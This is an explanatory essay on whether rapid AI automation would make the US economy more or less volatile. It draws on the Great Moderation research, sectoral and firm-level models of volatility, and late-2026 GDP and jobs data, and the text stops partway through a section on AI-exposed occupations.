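# Would Rapid AI Automation Make the Economy More or Less Volatile?

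## What macroeconomic volatility is and how automation could change it

Macroeconomic volatility is the size of the swings in a country's output, employment or inflation around their trend. Output here means real gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, adjusted for inflation. A country that grows 2% every year and one that alternates between growing 5% and shrinking 1% will grow by about the same amount over a decade, but the second will go through several slumps.

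AI-driven automation, in which software and robots take over tasks that firms used to pay people to do, could make those swings larger or smaller, and it is not obvious which. Better forecasts and quicker policy would tend to steady the economy, while over-investment, debt and lost wages would tend to destabilize it. The most important period is the transition, when automation is spreading but work, capital and institutions have not yet adjusted to it.

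### The business cycle, shocks and propagation

The business cycle is the alternation between expansions, when output and employment rise across most industries, and recessions, when they fall. The word "cycle" is slightly misleading because the timing is irregular. US expansions have lasted anywhere from about a year to more than ten.

Economists usually explain the business cycle in terms of shocks and propagation. A shock is an unexpected event that moves the economy, such as a war that drives up the oil price, a jump in productivity or a sudden loss of confidence among investors. Propagation is how the economy responds to a shock. Suppose a car maker loses orders and lays off a tenth of its staff. Those people stop eating out, restaurants cut shifts, and the bank that lent to the restaurants becomes more cautious about lending to anyone. Propagation of this kind can turn a small shock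 into a large slump, but the economy's response can also absorb the shock. If the laid-off workers receive unemployment benefit and the central bank cuts interest rates, the restaurants may lose very little business.

Economists judge whether output is too low or too high by comparing it with potential output, the amount an economy can sustain with normal use of its workers and equipment and without pushing inflation up. They can't observe potential output directly, so they estimate it. It grows when a country has more labour, more capital (buildings, machines, software) or higher total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. Economists calculate productivity growth as the part of output growth that labour and capital don't account for. Suppose output rises 3%, capital 3% and hours worked 1%, with a weight of one third on capital and two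 thirds on labour. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth and labour for about 0.7, and the other 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity.

Automation is hard to fit into this framework because it changes both actual and potential output, and not necessarily at the same rate. Firms pay for data centres and chips before the software running on them makes anyone more productive, so spending can grow faster than potential output. The software could also displace workers faster than they find other jobs, which would reduce their spending and leave the economy producing less than it could.

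### How economists measure the swings

Economists usually measure volatility by the standard deviation of growth, which is roughly the typical distance between growth in one period and average growth. If an economy grows 4%, 0%, 4% and 0% in successive years, its average growth is 2%. Growth in each year is 2 percentage points from that average, so the standard deviation is 2 percentage points.

American statisticians quote quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much output would grow over a full year at that quarter's pace. The 4.3% growth reported for the third quarter of 2026 was an actual rise in output of 1.1%, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). The standard deviation of annualised figures is therefore about four times that of the raw quarterly changes, so comparing a raw figure with an annualised one can make volatility seem to have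 risen when it hasn't.

The choice of trend matters more for automation. If an economy grows at exactly 2% a year for five years and then, because of AI, at exactly 7% for the next five, its growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points around the ten-year average of 4.5%. All of that variation comes from a single rise in the trend, with no boom or slump. To measure swings, researchers have to let the trend change over time, but during a transition it is hard to tell a changing trend from a boom.

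### Faster growth, higher unemployment and larger swings

Debates about AI and the economy often confuse volatility, which is the size of economic swings, with the rate of growth or the level of unemployment. Any combination of the three is possible. An economy that grows 6% every year is growing fast with no volatility in output. If unemployment stays at 9% for a decade, the economy has a serious problem, but its unemployment rate isn't volatile. A rate that moves between 3% and 8% is lower on average but much more volatile. So a forecast that AI will double growth, or permanently put a tenth of the workforce out of work, doesn't by itself imply more or less volatility.

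The three do affect one another. Mass layoffs within a single year are both a swing and a change in level. And when average growth is faster, growth has to drop further below its average before output falls.

### Bigger shocks or stronger propagation

A one-line model keeps shocks and propagation apart:

g(t) = ρ·g(t−1) + e(t)

Here g(t) is growth in period t, measured in percentage points above or below its average. The new shock in that period, e(t), has an average of zero and is independent of earlier shocks. Its standard deviation, σ, measures the size of the shocks. The strength of propagation is ρ, the share of last period's deviation that carries over into this one, which lies between 0 and 1.

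We can find the volatility of growth by taking the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of both sides. If σ and ρ stay constant, the variance of growth is the same in every period, so it equals ρ² times itself plus σ². Solving for the variance gives σ²/(1−ρ²), so the standard deviation is σ/√(1−ρ²). The last column of the table shows the total effect of one typical shock on the level of output, σ/(1−ρ).

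| Case | σ | ρ | Standard deviation of growth | Eventual effect of one typical shock on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.05 | 1.4% |
| Bigger shocks | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.57 | 2.1% |
| Stronger propagation | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.40 | 3.3% |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.10 | 5.0% |

Automation could change either σ or ρ. Unexpected breakthroughs, or investors suddenly deciding that AI profits will disappoint, would raise σ. Heavier debts and less wage income for households to fall back on would raise ρ. Some uses of AI should reduce volatility, for instance if better forecasts mean that firms are surprised by their sales less often.

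The bigger shocks produce a higher standard deviation than the stronger propagation does (1.57 against 1.40). But stronger propagation does more lasting damage, because each bad period makes the following ones worse, and the eventual loss of output from one typical shock more than doubles.

Policy can offset either change, but with different tools. If ρ has risen to 0.7, the government and central bank can return volatility to 1.05 by keeping lost income and tight credit from prolonging shocks, until ρ is back at 0.3. If σ has risen to 1.5, reducing ρ isn't enough, because the standard deviation of growth is still 1.5 even when ρ is zero and shocks die out at once. Policy would have to prevent some of the shocks or counter them in the same period they hit, which is much harder for a legislature or a central bank.

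How often output shrinks depends on average growth as well as volatility. Suppose growth is normally distributed, with an average of 2% and a standard deviation of 1.05 percentage points. Output then shrinks in about 3 periods out of 100. If AI raises the average to 4% and the standard deviation to 1.57 points, volatility rises by half, but output shrinks in only about 1 period out of 200. Rarer contractions would help, but people who borrowed or hired expecting 4% growth can still be in trouble at 1%.

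Among other simplifications, the model treats booms and slumps as symmetric and applies the same ρ to small and very large shocks. In a financial crisis, losses grow large enough that lenders start to fail, and shocks then propagate more strongly. A very large shock is therefore probably more dangerous than the formula implies.

### Why the speed of automation matters

A technology that eventually raises productivity by 30% would raise it by about 0.9% a year if the gain were spread over thirty years, which might barely seem unusual, but by 5.4% a year if it were spread over five.

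Suppose the same technology eliminates 15% of existing jobs. If careers last forty years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. In the slow case, 0.5% of jobs disappear each year, and employers can manage much of that by not replacing people who leave. In the fast case, 3% disappear each year, which is more than the retirement rate, so employers would have to dismiss people even if every retiree held one of the eliminated jobs.

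Rapid automation is a risk for lenders because borrowers can lose their business before they have repaid their loans. If automation spreads through the call-centre industry over thirty years, a bank with a ten-year loan to a call-centre company will be repaid before most of the change has happened. If it takes five years, the company's customers will leave while that loan and the bank's loans to the company's competitors are still outstanding.

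Central banks have to estimate potential output while it is changing. If a central bank recognises only half of the productivity gain as it happens, then after two years its estimate will be too low by less than 1% in the slow case and by more than 5% in the fast case. An error of 5% is large enough for the bank to fight overheating that does not exist, and changes in interest rates commonly take more than a year to have their full effect.

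Fast growth is not volatile by definition. If everyone knew the path in advance, growth of 5.4% a year could be perfectly smooth, and the extra income would give governments more money to compensate people who lose out. Speed raises volatility to the extent that people guess wrong about the path and have less time to correct their guesses before the next surprise.

### The US economy in late 2026

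The United States is in the middle of an AI investment boom, and its figures on growth, unemployment and hiring are mixed. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates in its latest release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, up from 2.2% in the second. Its advance estimate for the third quarter, released in October, was 3.4%.

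Investment accounted for much of the growth. In the advance figures, business investment grew at a 12.7% annual rate, which Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, described as the fastest since 2020. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that spending rose at a rate of 37.4% on information-processing equipment and 9.6% on software, while housing investment fell 3.3%. After the November revision, business investment growth stood at 16.1%, according to 牛 (2026) in *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*.

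A large part of the equipment comes from abroad. An imported server counts as investment, but statisticians then subtract it as an import because GDP measures only domestic production. *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that net trade took 3.3 percentage points off growth in the advance estimate. After the revision, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. If American firms suddenly stopped buying servers, much of the initial drop in production would therefore occur in foreign factories, whereas a halt in building data centres and power stations would reduce American output directly.

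The labour market data are harder to interpret. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) report *The Employment Situation* (2026). But the labour force shrank by about a million people over that year and the number in work barely changed, so the lower rate does not reflect a hiring boom. Payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, a change BLS called essentially nil, while economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Job growth has not shown a steady decline that could be attributed to AI. Average monthly gains were about 165,000 in 2019, 10,000 in 2025 and 71,000 in 2026 through November, according to Hamrick (2026) in *The Brief, Briefly*.

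So growth is faster, unemployment is lower and hiring is weak, but these numbers can't show whether the swings have become larger. A chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows annualised growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth, but quarterly figures often vary that much. Some of the movement also comes from measurement. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5%, and a month later BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put it at 2.2%. IANS reported that much of the later upward revision to third-quarter investment came from new data on software prices. Other shocks also affected the economy, including higher energy prices from the fighting with Iran and high mortgage rates.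 Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"*, cited a running estimate of 2.9% for fourth-quarter growth, a slowdown that would be normal in any decade.

One boom provides too little data to measure a change in volatility reliably. With seven quarters of growth data, even if we assume that the quarters are independent and normally distributed, the 95% range for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.64 to 2.2 times the measured one. A rise of half, like the one from bigger shocks in the table, would be too small to detect. Twenty quarters narrow the range to between 0.76 and 1.46 times, just enough to detect such a rise. Economists needed more than a decade of data to recognise the Great Moderation, the fall in US volatility that began around 1984. If automation takes only five years, the transition will be over by the time economists can tell from the growth figures whether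 it was volatile.

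## Why output became steadier after 1984

The fall in US economic volatility that began around 1984 is the clearest precedent for a lasting change in volatility, and economists still disagree about its cause. Some credit good luck, meaning that the shocks hitting the economy became smaller. Others credit better monetary policy or structural changes that helped the economy absorb shocks. The cause matters for AI because larger shocks could return at any time, while good policy or a sturdier economy might still limit volatility when a new technology arrives.

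### How economists found the break

Two pairs of researchers independently dated the change to the first quarter of 1984. Kim and Nelson (1999), in *Has The U.S. Economy Become More Stable?*, used a model in which the economy switches between booms and recessions, and allowed its behaviour to change once at an unknown date. That quarter was the most probable date. McConnell and Perez Quiros (1998), in *Output Fluctuations in the United States*, an early version of an article they published in 2000, found the same date with a simpler model.

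They used essentially the same one-line equation for growth as before, in which ρ is the strength of propagation. They fitted it to quarterly growth from 1953 to 1997 and searched for the date at which the typical size of the shocks changed most. From 1984, the standard deviation of the shocks was about half its earlier level, down from about 1.1 percentage points to about 0.5. The estimate of ρ rose from 0.33 to 0.41, so propagation had if anything become slightly stronger, though the difference was too small to be statistically significant.

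Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, measured output growth over four quarters, which smooths out some of the noise in quarterly figures. The standard deviation of growth was 2.0 percentage points in the 1960s, 2.7 in the 1970s, 2.6 in the 1980s and 1.5 from 1990 to 2001. It was 2.7 before 1984 and 1.6 after. With data up to early 2007, Giannone, Lenza and Reichlin (2007), in *Explaining the Great Moderation*, put the post-1984 figure at 1.28. Average growth fell only slightly, from 3.3% to 3.0% a year.

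Volatility fell across most of the economy. Stock and Watson found that the volatility of employment growth fell by more than a third and that of house building by almost half. Business investment, which now includes servers and data centres, was an exception. Its standard deviation fell by only 13%, and they could not detect a break in the size of its shocks.

Blanchard and Simon (2001), in *The Long and Large Decline in U.S. Output Volatility*, argued that volatility had been declining for decades rather than falling suddenly, and that the turbulent 1970s were a temporary interruption. A slow decline would fit slow causes, such as the spread of consumer credit, whereas a sudden one would point to something that changed within a few years. Stock and Watson tested a model that allowed for both a trend and a break. For GDP, only the break was statistically significant, although their 95% range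 for its date ran from 1982 to 1989.

### Smaller shocks

The main evidence for good luck comes from a counterfactual that combines the shocks of one period with the propagation of another. Stock and Watson first split their data into 1960–1983 and 1984–2001. For each period, they estimated a forecasting model with four variables: GDP growth, the change in inflation, growth in commodity prices and the federal funds rate, the interest rate that the Federal Reserve (the US central bank) controls. The model forecast each variable from the previous four quarters of all four. Its coefficients represent propagation because they describe how a disturbance spreads from one variable to the others over time. Stock and Watson treated the model's forecast errors as the shocks.

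Each model came close to reproducing the volatility of its own period. The early model implied a standard deviation of 2.76 for four-quarter growth, compared with an actual figure of 2.71, and the later model implied 1.43, compared with an actual 1.59.

Finally, they combined each period's coefficients with the other period's shocks. The standard deviation was 2.63 with the later coefficients and the earlier shocks, almost as high as in the 1970s, and 1.48 with the earlier coefficients and the later shocks. By this test, the smaller shocks account for nearly all of the decline. McConnell and Perez Quiros's estimates give the same result. Their equation implies a standard deviation of quarterly growth of 1.16 before 1984 and 0.55 after, and putting the earlier shocks into the later equation raises it to 1.20.

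Identifying which shocks had shrunk was harder. Stock and Watson found that the standard deviation of shocks that permanently change labour productivity had fallen by a quarter, enough to explain about 15% of the fall in the variance of GDP growth. Smaller swings in commodity prices explained a similar share, although oil prices were nearly three times as variable after 1984 as before. Altogether, they attributed 20–30% of the moderation to shocks they could identify and another 40–60% to "unknown forms of good luck". The second category is the part of the forecast errors they could not explain, and calling it luck assumes that nothing else made the errors smaller.

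In *The Great Moderation*, a speech he gave as a Federal Reserve governor, Bernanke (2004) doubted that the world had become so much calmer. He noted that tensions in the Middle East had hardly declined, new technology kept disrupting the economy, and the 1990s brought a series of financial crises abroad.

Giannone and colleagues raised a more technical objection, based on forecast accuracy. In the one-line equation, past growth predicts a share ρ² of the variance of growth, however large the shocks are. So if only the shocks had shrunk, good forecasters should have kept their advantage over naive ones, but they lost most of it. Before 1985, the mean squared error of Federal Reserve staff forecasts of GDP growth four quarters ahead was 42% of the error from assuming average past growth. After 1985, it was 89%.

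Giannone and colleagues concluded that the four-variable models left out information. If stock prices fall before a slump, for example, a model without stock prices will treat the slump as a shock, even though investors saw it coming. So they repeated the swap with nineteen variables, including stock prices, unemployment, hours worked and consumption. The table compares their results with Stock and Watson's, which use data to 2001. All figures are standard deviations of GDP growth over four quarters, in percentage points. In the columns with data to 2007, the first two rows are the observed values.

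| Propagation from | Shocks from | 4 variables, data to 2001 | 4 variables, data to 2007 | 19 variables, data to 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1984 | Before 1984 | 2.76 | 2.68 | 2.68 |
| After 1984 | After 1984 | 1.43 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| After 1984 | Before 1984 | 2.63 | 2.33 | 1.30 |
| Before 1984 | After 1984 | 1.48 | 1.21 | 1.90 |

With nineteen variables in the model, the change in how shocks spread through the economy can alone produce the whole decline in volatility. But smaller shocks would still produce more than half of it without that change. (The two shares add up to more than 100% because the effects multiply.) So the paper's subtitle, *It Is Not the Shocks*, overstates its results.

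The large model also has many coefficients to estimate from little data. Each equation uses four quarters of history for each of nineteen variables, which gives 76 coefficients, and each period has only about 100 quarters of data. Giannone and colleagues dealt with this by pulling the estimates towards a simple default in which each variable stays near its last value. This is a standard technique, but it makes the measured propagation depend partly on the default. I don't think the swap can settle the matter either way.

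### Better monetary policy

Bernanke thought monetary policy deserved more credit. In his account, policymakers in the late 1960s and 1970s believed they could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting a little more inflation, and they blamed the inflation that followed on unions, large firms and oil producers. The Federal Reserve let inflation build, tightened sharply, then eased again, and these reversals made both output and prices more volatile.

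If inflation rises by one percentage point and the central bank raises its interest rate by only half a point, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, which encourages spending and pushes inflation up further. Stock and Watson estimate that the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by about 0.75 points for each extra point of inflation in 1960–1978, and by about 1.75 points after 1984.

Evidence from other countries also suggests that policy played a role. Blanchard and Simon found that output became steadier in the other large industrial economies too, though Japan's later became more volatile again. These countries brought inflation down at different times, and volatile inflation was still associated with volatile output after Blanchard and Simon controlled for shocks common to all of them.

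Stock and Watson estimated policy's contribution by building a small model of spending, inflation and interest rates and changing only the Federal Reserve's policy rule. With the shocks and propagation of 1960–1978, the newer rule reduced the standard deviation of growth from 2.54 to 2.41. That is 14% of the total fall in variance, and most of their other plausible assumptions gave between 10% and 25%. In their 2002 working paper, the share was 20–30%. The estimate rises if spending is more sensitive to interest rates or if firms give more weight to the future when setting prices, and economists disagree about both.

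Bernanke replied that better policy can look like good luck. Researchers infer shocks from whatever their models fail to predict. If people trust the central bank to control inflation, a jump in the oil price no longer sets off a round of wage and price increases, so the same event produces a smaller forecast error.

Benati and Surico (2007), in *Vector Autoregression Analysis and the Great Moderation*, tested whether statistical analysis could mistake better monetary policy for good luck. They simulated an economy in which the true shocks stayed the same size and only the central bank's rule changed, from a weak response to inflation to a strong one. They then analysed the simulated data as if they did not know the cause. The variance of the measured shocks fell by 84% for the output gap (the difference between actual and potential output) and by 65% for inflation. Swapping the estimated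 policy rules between the two simulations also wrongly indicated that good luck had made the economy steadier, when only policy had changed.

This is a serious problem for the 10–25% estimate, since the same method could have missed a much larger effect. But it doesn't show that policy caused the actual moderation. Bernanke himself noted that the change in policy may not have been sudden enough to explain such a sharp fall in volatility, and that output was still quite volatile in the 1950s, when inflation was stable.

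### A different economic structure

Structural explanations include better inventory control, the shift from manufacturing to services, and easier access to credit. Easier credit could help explain why house building became steadier. Over the 1970s and 1980s, lenders introduced adjustable-rate mortgages and began to sell bundles of loans to investors, so a rise in interest rates was less likely to cut off mortgage lending altogether. The main weakness of this explanation is timing. The lending changes took many years, but Stock and Watson estimated that the standard deviation of growth in house building fell from 14.2 percentage points in 1981 to 6.0 in 1985.

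The other structural explanations also fit the timing or size of the decline in volatility poorly, and Stock and Watson attributed none of the decline to them. Giannone and colleagues' nineteen-variable result supports structural explanations much more strongly, but a change in how shocks spread through the economy could come from policy as well as structure, and their method does not separate the two.

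Evidence also suggests that the smaller size of the shocks was not the only change. In *On the Sources of the Great Moderation*, Galí and Gambetti found large changes in how output, hours worked and productivity move together, which smaller shocks alone would not produce. Kim and Nelson found that the gap between growth rates in booms and recessions had narrowed, and that this mattered at least as much as any fall in the size of shocks.

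A mixture of the three causes seems most likely. Stock and Watson's ranges imply that good luck explains 60–90% of the change, but this is best read as an upper estimate because their method can count the effects of policy and structure as luck.

### What 2008 and 2020 changed

By 2003 some economists thought severe slumps were over. Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate, told the American Economic Association that year that the problem of preventing depressions had "been solved, for all practical purposes", according to MR Online's *Bernanke and "The Great Moderation" Four Years Later*. Bernanke was more careful, and ended his speech by saying that the debate remained open. Stock and Watson had warned that the calm "could well be a hiatus".

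US output fell by about 4% between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009, which is evidence against the view that stable inflation is enough to keep output steady. It is less clear whether the fall confirms the good-luck explanation, because its size depended on how losses spread through the banking system. The initial losses came from mortgages, and they did so much damage because banks had borrowed heavily and were exposed to one another.

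Growth became steady again after the 2008 recession. From 2010 to 2019, calendar-year growth stayed between about 1.5% and 3%, with a standard deviation of a little over 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.7 in the expansion of 1992–2000. Neither period includes a recession, so both figures understate volatility, but they suggest that 2008 interrupted the Great Moderation without ending it. In *The Great Moderation in Historical Perspective*, Gadea, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós used a century and a half of data and found two robust breaks in volatility, at the end of the Second World War and in the mid-1980s. They also concluded that the Great Moderation still holds.

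The pandemic makes the standard deviation of quarterly growth hard to use as a measure of volatility. Output fell by about 8% in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by about 8% in the third. If growth over twenty years had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, replacing just two of the eighty quarters with those figures would raise it to about 1.4. Including 2020 can therefore make volatility appear to have more than doubled, even if growth in all the other quarters was as steady as before.

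Growth was again between about 2.5% and 3% in 2022, 2023 and 2024, even though consumer price inflation reached 9% in 2022 and the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by more than five percentage points. This is some evidence against the idea that volatile inflation and volatile output go together, though three years is a short time. Since 1984 the US economy seems to have had long quiet stretches and occasional very large slumps, so a single standard deviation describes its volatility poorly.

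### Did the calm encourage borrowing?

One explanation for this pattern is that calm leads people to take more risk. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of stability encourage borrowers and lenders to take on more debt, until a modest disappointment can cause a crisis. *The Great Moderation*, a 2009 blog post, applied his idea to the years before the 2008 crash, arguing that firms held less capital and worried less about running short of cash because the economy had become more predictable.

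Suppose a bank keeps enough equity to cover a loss of three standard deviations on its assets. If the standard deviation is 4%, it needs equity worth 12% of its assets, so its leverage is about 8. After a long calm, the measured standard deviation falls to 2%. Its rule now requires only 6%, and its leverage doubles to about 17. If the old conditions return and the bank loses 8% of its assets, it fails, though it would have survived the same loss with its original 12%.

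The bank has followed its rule correctly throughout, but it mistakenly treated data from a calm period as evidence that large losses had become less likely. GDP growth may look steadier than ever while the bank's leverage is rising.

It is hard to say how much of the borrowing before 2008 was due to steady growth, because low interest rates, rising house prices and the market in mortgage securities also encouraged debt. Growth was even steadier in the 2010s, yet US households reduced their debts relative to their incomes and regulators made banks hold more equity. Steady growth probably makes heavy borrowing more tempting, but regulation and recent memories of a crisis can prevent it.

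### What each explanation implies for AI

If smaller shocks caused the Great Moderation, AI could undo it by making shocks large again. Stock and Watson's figures allow a rough estimate of how large they would have to be. If productivity shocks returned to their pre-1984 size and nothing else changed, the standard deviation of four-quarter growth would rise only from about 1.6 to 1.8 percentage points, because smaller productivity shocks explain little of the decline in volatility. To restore the full volatility of 1960–1983, productivity shocks alone would have to grow to about two and a half times their post-1984 size. Rapid automation could conceivably cause shocks that large, but only if it took people by surprise.

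If policy was the main cause, the effect of AI on volatility depends heavily on whether central banks understand how AI is changing potential output. Bernanke noted that policymakers in the 1970s had trouble telling a productivity slowdown from an ordinary slump, so they stimulated the economy too much. With AI, the danger is instead that they tighten too much. Stock and Watson's estimates suggest the damage would be limited, because returning to the Federal Reserve's old rule in the post-1984 economy raises the standard deviation of growth only from 1.41 to 1.67. If Benati and Surico are right that such methods can hide the effect of policy, the damage could be much greater.

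If structural change in the economy was the main reason output became steadier, the size of the shocks AI causes matters less than how AI changes the way firms and households respond to them. Smoother production would prolong this steadiness, while heavier debts or less secure incomes would work against it.

If the first few years of rapid automation go smoothly, lenders may therefore finance the next data centres with more debt and less equity, just as a larger shock becomes possible.

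## Growth of volatile sectors and very large firms

An economy's volatility depends partly on what it produces. Productivity is more erratic in oil drilling than in most industries, so a country's economy can become steadier if it drills less, even if no individual industry becomes steadier. *The Great Diversification and its Undoing* (Carvalho and Gabaix, 2013) argued that such shifts explain most of the Great Moderation. The growth of AI could have the opposite effect, because the main industry producing it has been one of the most volatile in the United States.

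### How a shock to one industry reaches GDP

Carvalho and Gabaix's formula is:

volatility of GDP growth = ((1+ψ)/α) · √Σ(S_i/Y)²σ_i²

S_i is the sales of industry i, Y is GDP, and the ratio S_i/Y is the industry's Domar weight. The weights add up to more than one because they use total sales, including sales to other firms. Total sales are used because a plastics factory that becomes 1% more productive makes 1% more plastic from the same inputs, and the extra plastic is worth 1% of its sales. σ_i is the standard deviation of the industry's annual growth in total factor productivity. The whole square root is the underlying volatility, which is how volatile national productivity would be if each shock began in a single industry and the shocks were independent.

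Because the formula squares the weights, large industries matter far more than small ones. An industry with sales of 10% of GDP and a σ of 5% contributes 0.5 percentage points of underlying volatility. Ten independent industries with sales of 1% of GDP each and the same σ together contribute only 0.16 points, because their good and bad years partly cancel.

The first part of the formula, (1+ψ)/α, is a multiplier. ψ measures how strongly the amount of work people do responds to pay, and α is the labour share. When productivity rises, people work more and firms use more capital, so GDP rises by more than productivity does. Carvalho and Gabaix set ψ at 2 and α at two thirds, which gives a multiplier of 4.5.

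The formula is much better at explaining changes in volatility than its level. Underlying volatility averaged 0.90% from 1960 to 2008, so a multiplier of 4.5 implies GDP volatility of about 4%. Carvalho and Gabaix's own regression implies that GDP volatility actually averaged about 1.4%. They subtract the average from each series and test only whether the two move together.

### Steel, oil and finance

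To explain the Great Moderation, they held the volatility (σ) of each of 77 US industries fixed and let only the industries' weights change. This was reasonable because they could not detect a change in volatility after 1984 in 65 of the 77.

Construction, metals, machinery and car making accounted for 30% of the underlying variance in 1960 and only 10% by 1990. High oil prices interrupted this decline by raising sales of oil and coal products relative to GDP. By 1981, energy accounted for 41% of the variance, but volatility fell when oil prices later dropped. Finance then grew to account for about a fifth of the variance, and by 2008 underlying volatility was back at its mid-1980s level.

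It is uncertain how much of the Great Moderation this explains. Carvalho and Gabaix made four calculations, which gave 36%, 60%, 75% and 100%, and averaged them to get 68%. The 100% figure is weak evidence because it means only that, with fewer than fifty years of data, they could no longer detect a break in volatility after allowing for the industry mix. Their result is also hard to reconcile with Stock and Watson's, who attributed none of the decline to structural change. Part of the disagreement may come from how causes are classified, since in a model without separate industries, a shrinking steel industry would appear as smaller shocks and so be counted as good luck.

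### When one firm is large enough to matter

The same reasoning applies to firms. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) begins with an economy of a million equal firms, each with a volatility of 12%. If their shocks are independent, the economy's volatility is 12% divided by the square root of a million, or 0.012%, which is far too small to cause a business cycle.

Firms vary greatly in size. The sales of the 100 largest US firms averaged 29% of GDP, and good years at much smaller firms can't cancel a bad year at a very large one. With the US distribution of firm sizes, volatility falls in proportion to 1/ln N as the number of firms N grows, rather than 1/√N. Going from ten thousand firms to a million would then reduce volatility by a third instead of by 90%. Using sales in 2008, Gabaix calculated that shocks to individual firms produce productivity swings of 0.63%.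 With a multiplier of 2.6, lower than the one above, these become GDP swings of 1.7%, about the size of actual business cycles.

He then measured how far productivity growth at each of the top 100 firms differed from the group's average, and weighted the differences by sales. These weighted differences explained about a third of the variation in US growth. But if the largest firms are unusually sensitive to interest rates or consumer confidence, subtracting the average doesn't remove those influences, so some economy-wide shocks will look like shocks to single firms.

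Other research suggests a smaller effect. Yeh (2021), in *Can an Individual Large Firm Impact the U.S. Business Cycle?*, used Census Bureau records of all US employers and found that the largest firms are the least volatile, so their shocks explain at most 15% of US fluctuations. Mandel and Veetil (2026), in *Shock Propagation and Macroeconomic Fluctuations*, simulated the network of US suppliers and customers and let new shocks arrive before firms had adjusted to the old ones. The incomplete adjustments partly cancelled, and volatility was about a tenth of what it would have been if firms had fully adjusted to each shock before the next. However, the simulated firms hold no inventories, and in earlier models where unsold goods pile up, slow adjustment made fluctuations larger.

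Shocks to the hyperscalers could therefore move US output, but Yeh's estimate suggests that most of the business cycle would still come from elsewhere.

### What AI production has added so far

*Is the AI Boom Volatility-Biased Technological Change?* (Muñoz Henao and Sly, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, applies Carvalho and Gabaix's formula to AI. It uses official data on sales and productivity in 61 private industries from 1997 to 2024, together with Carvalho and Gabaix's longer series. It counts two industries as producers of AI: information and data processing services, and a broad group of professional, scientific and technical services. The table compares these with the industries behind the IT boom. Each weight is sales as a percentage of GDP, and the last two columns show each industry's share of the underlying variance.

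| Industry | σ (%) | Weight, 2000 | Weight, 2024 | Share, 2000 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information and data processing | 11.2 | 0.69 | 2.96 | 0.6% | 12.2% |
| Miscellaneous professional and technical services | 2.11 | 6.67 | 7.55 | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Computers and electronics | 5.28 | 5.43 | 1.37 | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| Broadcasting and telecoms | 3.65 | 5.30 | 3.00 | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Computer systems design | 2.51 | 2.07 | 2.42 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
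| Median industry | 3.38 | 1.62 | 1.46 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Muñoz Henao and Sly found that the growth of AI production raised the underlying volatility of US output by 2.8% between 2019 and 2024. That is a rise of 2.8% in the standard deviation, not of 2.8 percentage points. Nearly all of it came from data processing, whose weight rose by 0.77 points to 2.96%, so it must have been about 2.19% in 2019. (The paper's introduction instead describes a near-doubling from 1.5% to 3%, which would imply a rise in volatility of nearly 5%.)

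The result is easy to check. Data processing's contribution to the variance rose by 0.05, from (0.0219 × 11.2)² = 0.060 in 2019 to (0.0296 × 11.2)² = 0.110 in 2024. The 2024 contribution was 12.2% of the total variance, which implies a total of 0.90, and the paper's other figures imply a total of about 0.86 in 2019. Adding 0.05 to a total of about 0.875, roughly midway between the two, raises the variance by 5.7% and the standard deviation by 2.8%.

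The effect was 3.5 times that of the IT boom of the late 1990s, which raised underlying volatility by about 0.8%. IT industries at the time were much larger than data processing is now, but their productivity was steadier.

The AI effect is smaller than the comparison suggests. It is about a fifth of the decline from shrinking manufacturing between 1960 and 1990, and a quarter of the increase from oil and gas in the late 1970s. With the multiplier of 4.5, it would add a little over 0.1 percentage points to the standard deviation of GDP growth, far too little to see in the growth figures. The table also implies that the industry mix was about 5% less volatile in 2024 than in 2000. The decline of US computer manufacturing over those years removed more variance than the growth of data processing added after 2019.

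The estimate depends heavily on σ, which is based on a period when data processing was mostly a small industry and which included the dot-com crash. Large, established cloud companies may be steadier. If the true σ is half as high, volatility rises by about 0.8%, no more than in the IT boom. Past volatility can also understate future volatility. Just before the 2008 crisis, finance was one of the few industries whose productivity seemed to have become steadier since 1984.

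However, the data stop in 2024, before most of the current boom, and the effect grows with the square of a sector's weight. If data processing doubled again to about 6% of GDP with the same σ, underlying volatility would rise by another 17%, about as much as Carvalho and Gabaix found it fell between 1970–1984 and 1985–2000. The formula also covers only productivity shocks, so a collapse in spending on data centres would add further volatility.

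### Jobs exposed to AI

Muñoz Henao and Sly also asked whether people use AI in occupations where employment is already volatile. They matched employment data for 739 occupations from 1997 to 2024 with the Anthropic Economic Index, which scores each occupation partly by how much people use Anthropic's AI for that occupation's tasks. The score was zero for 401 occupations and positive for 338.

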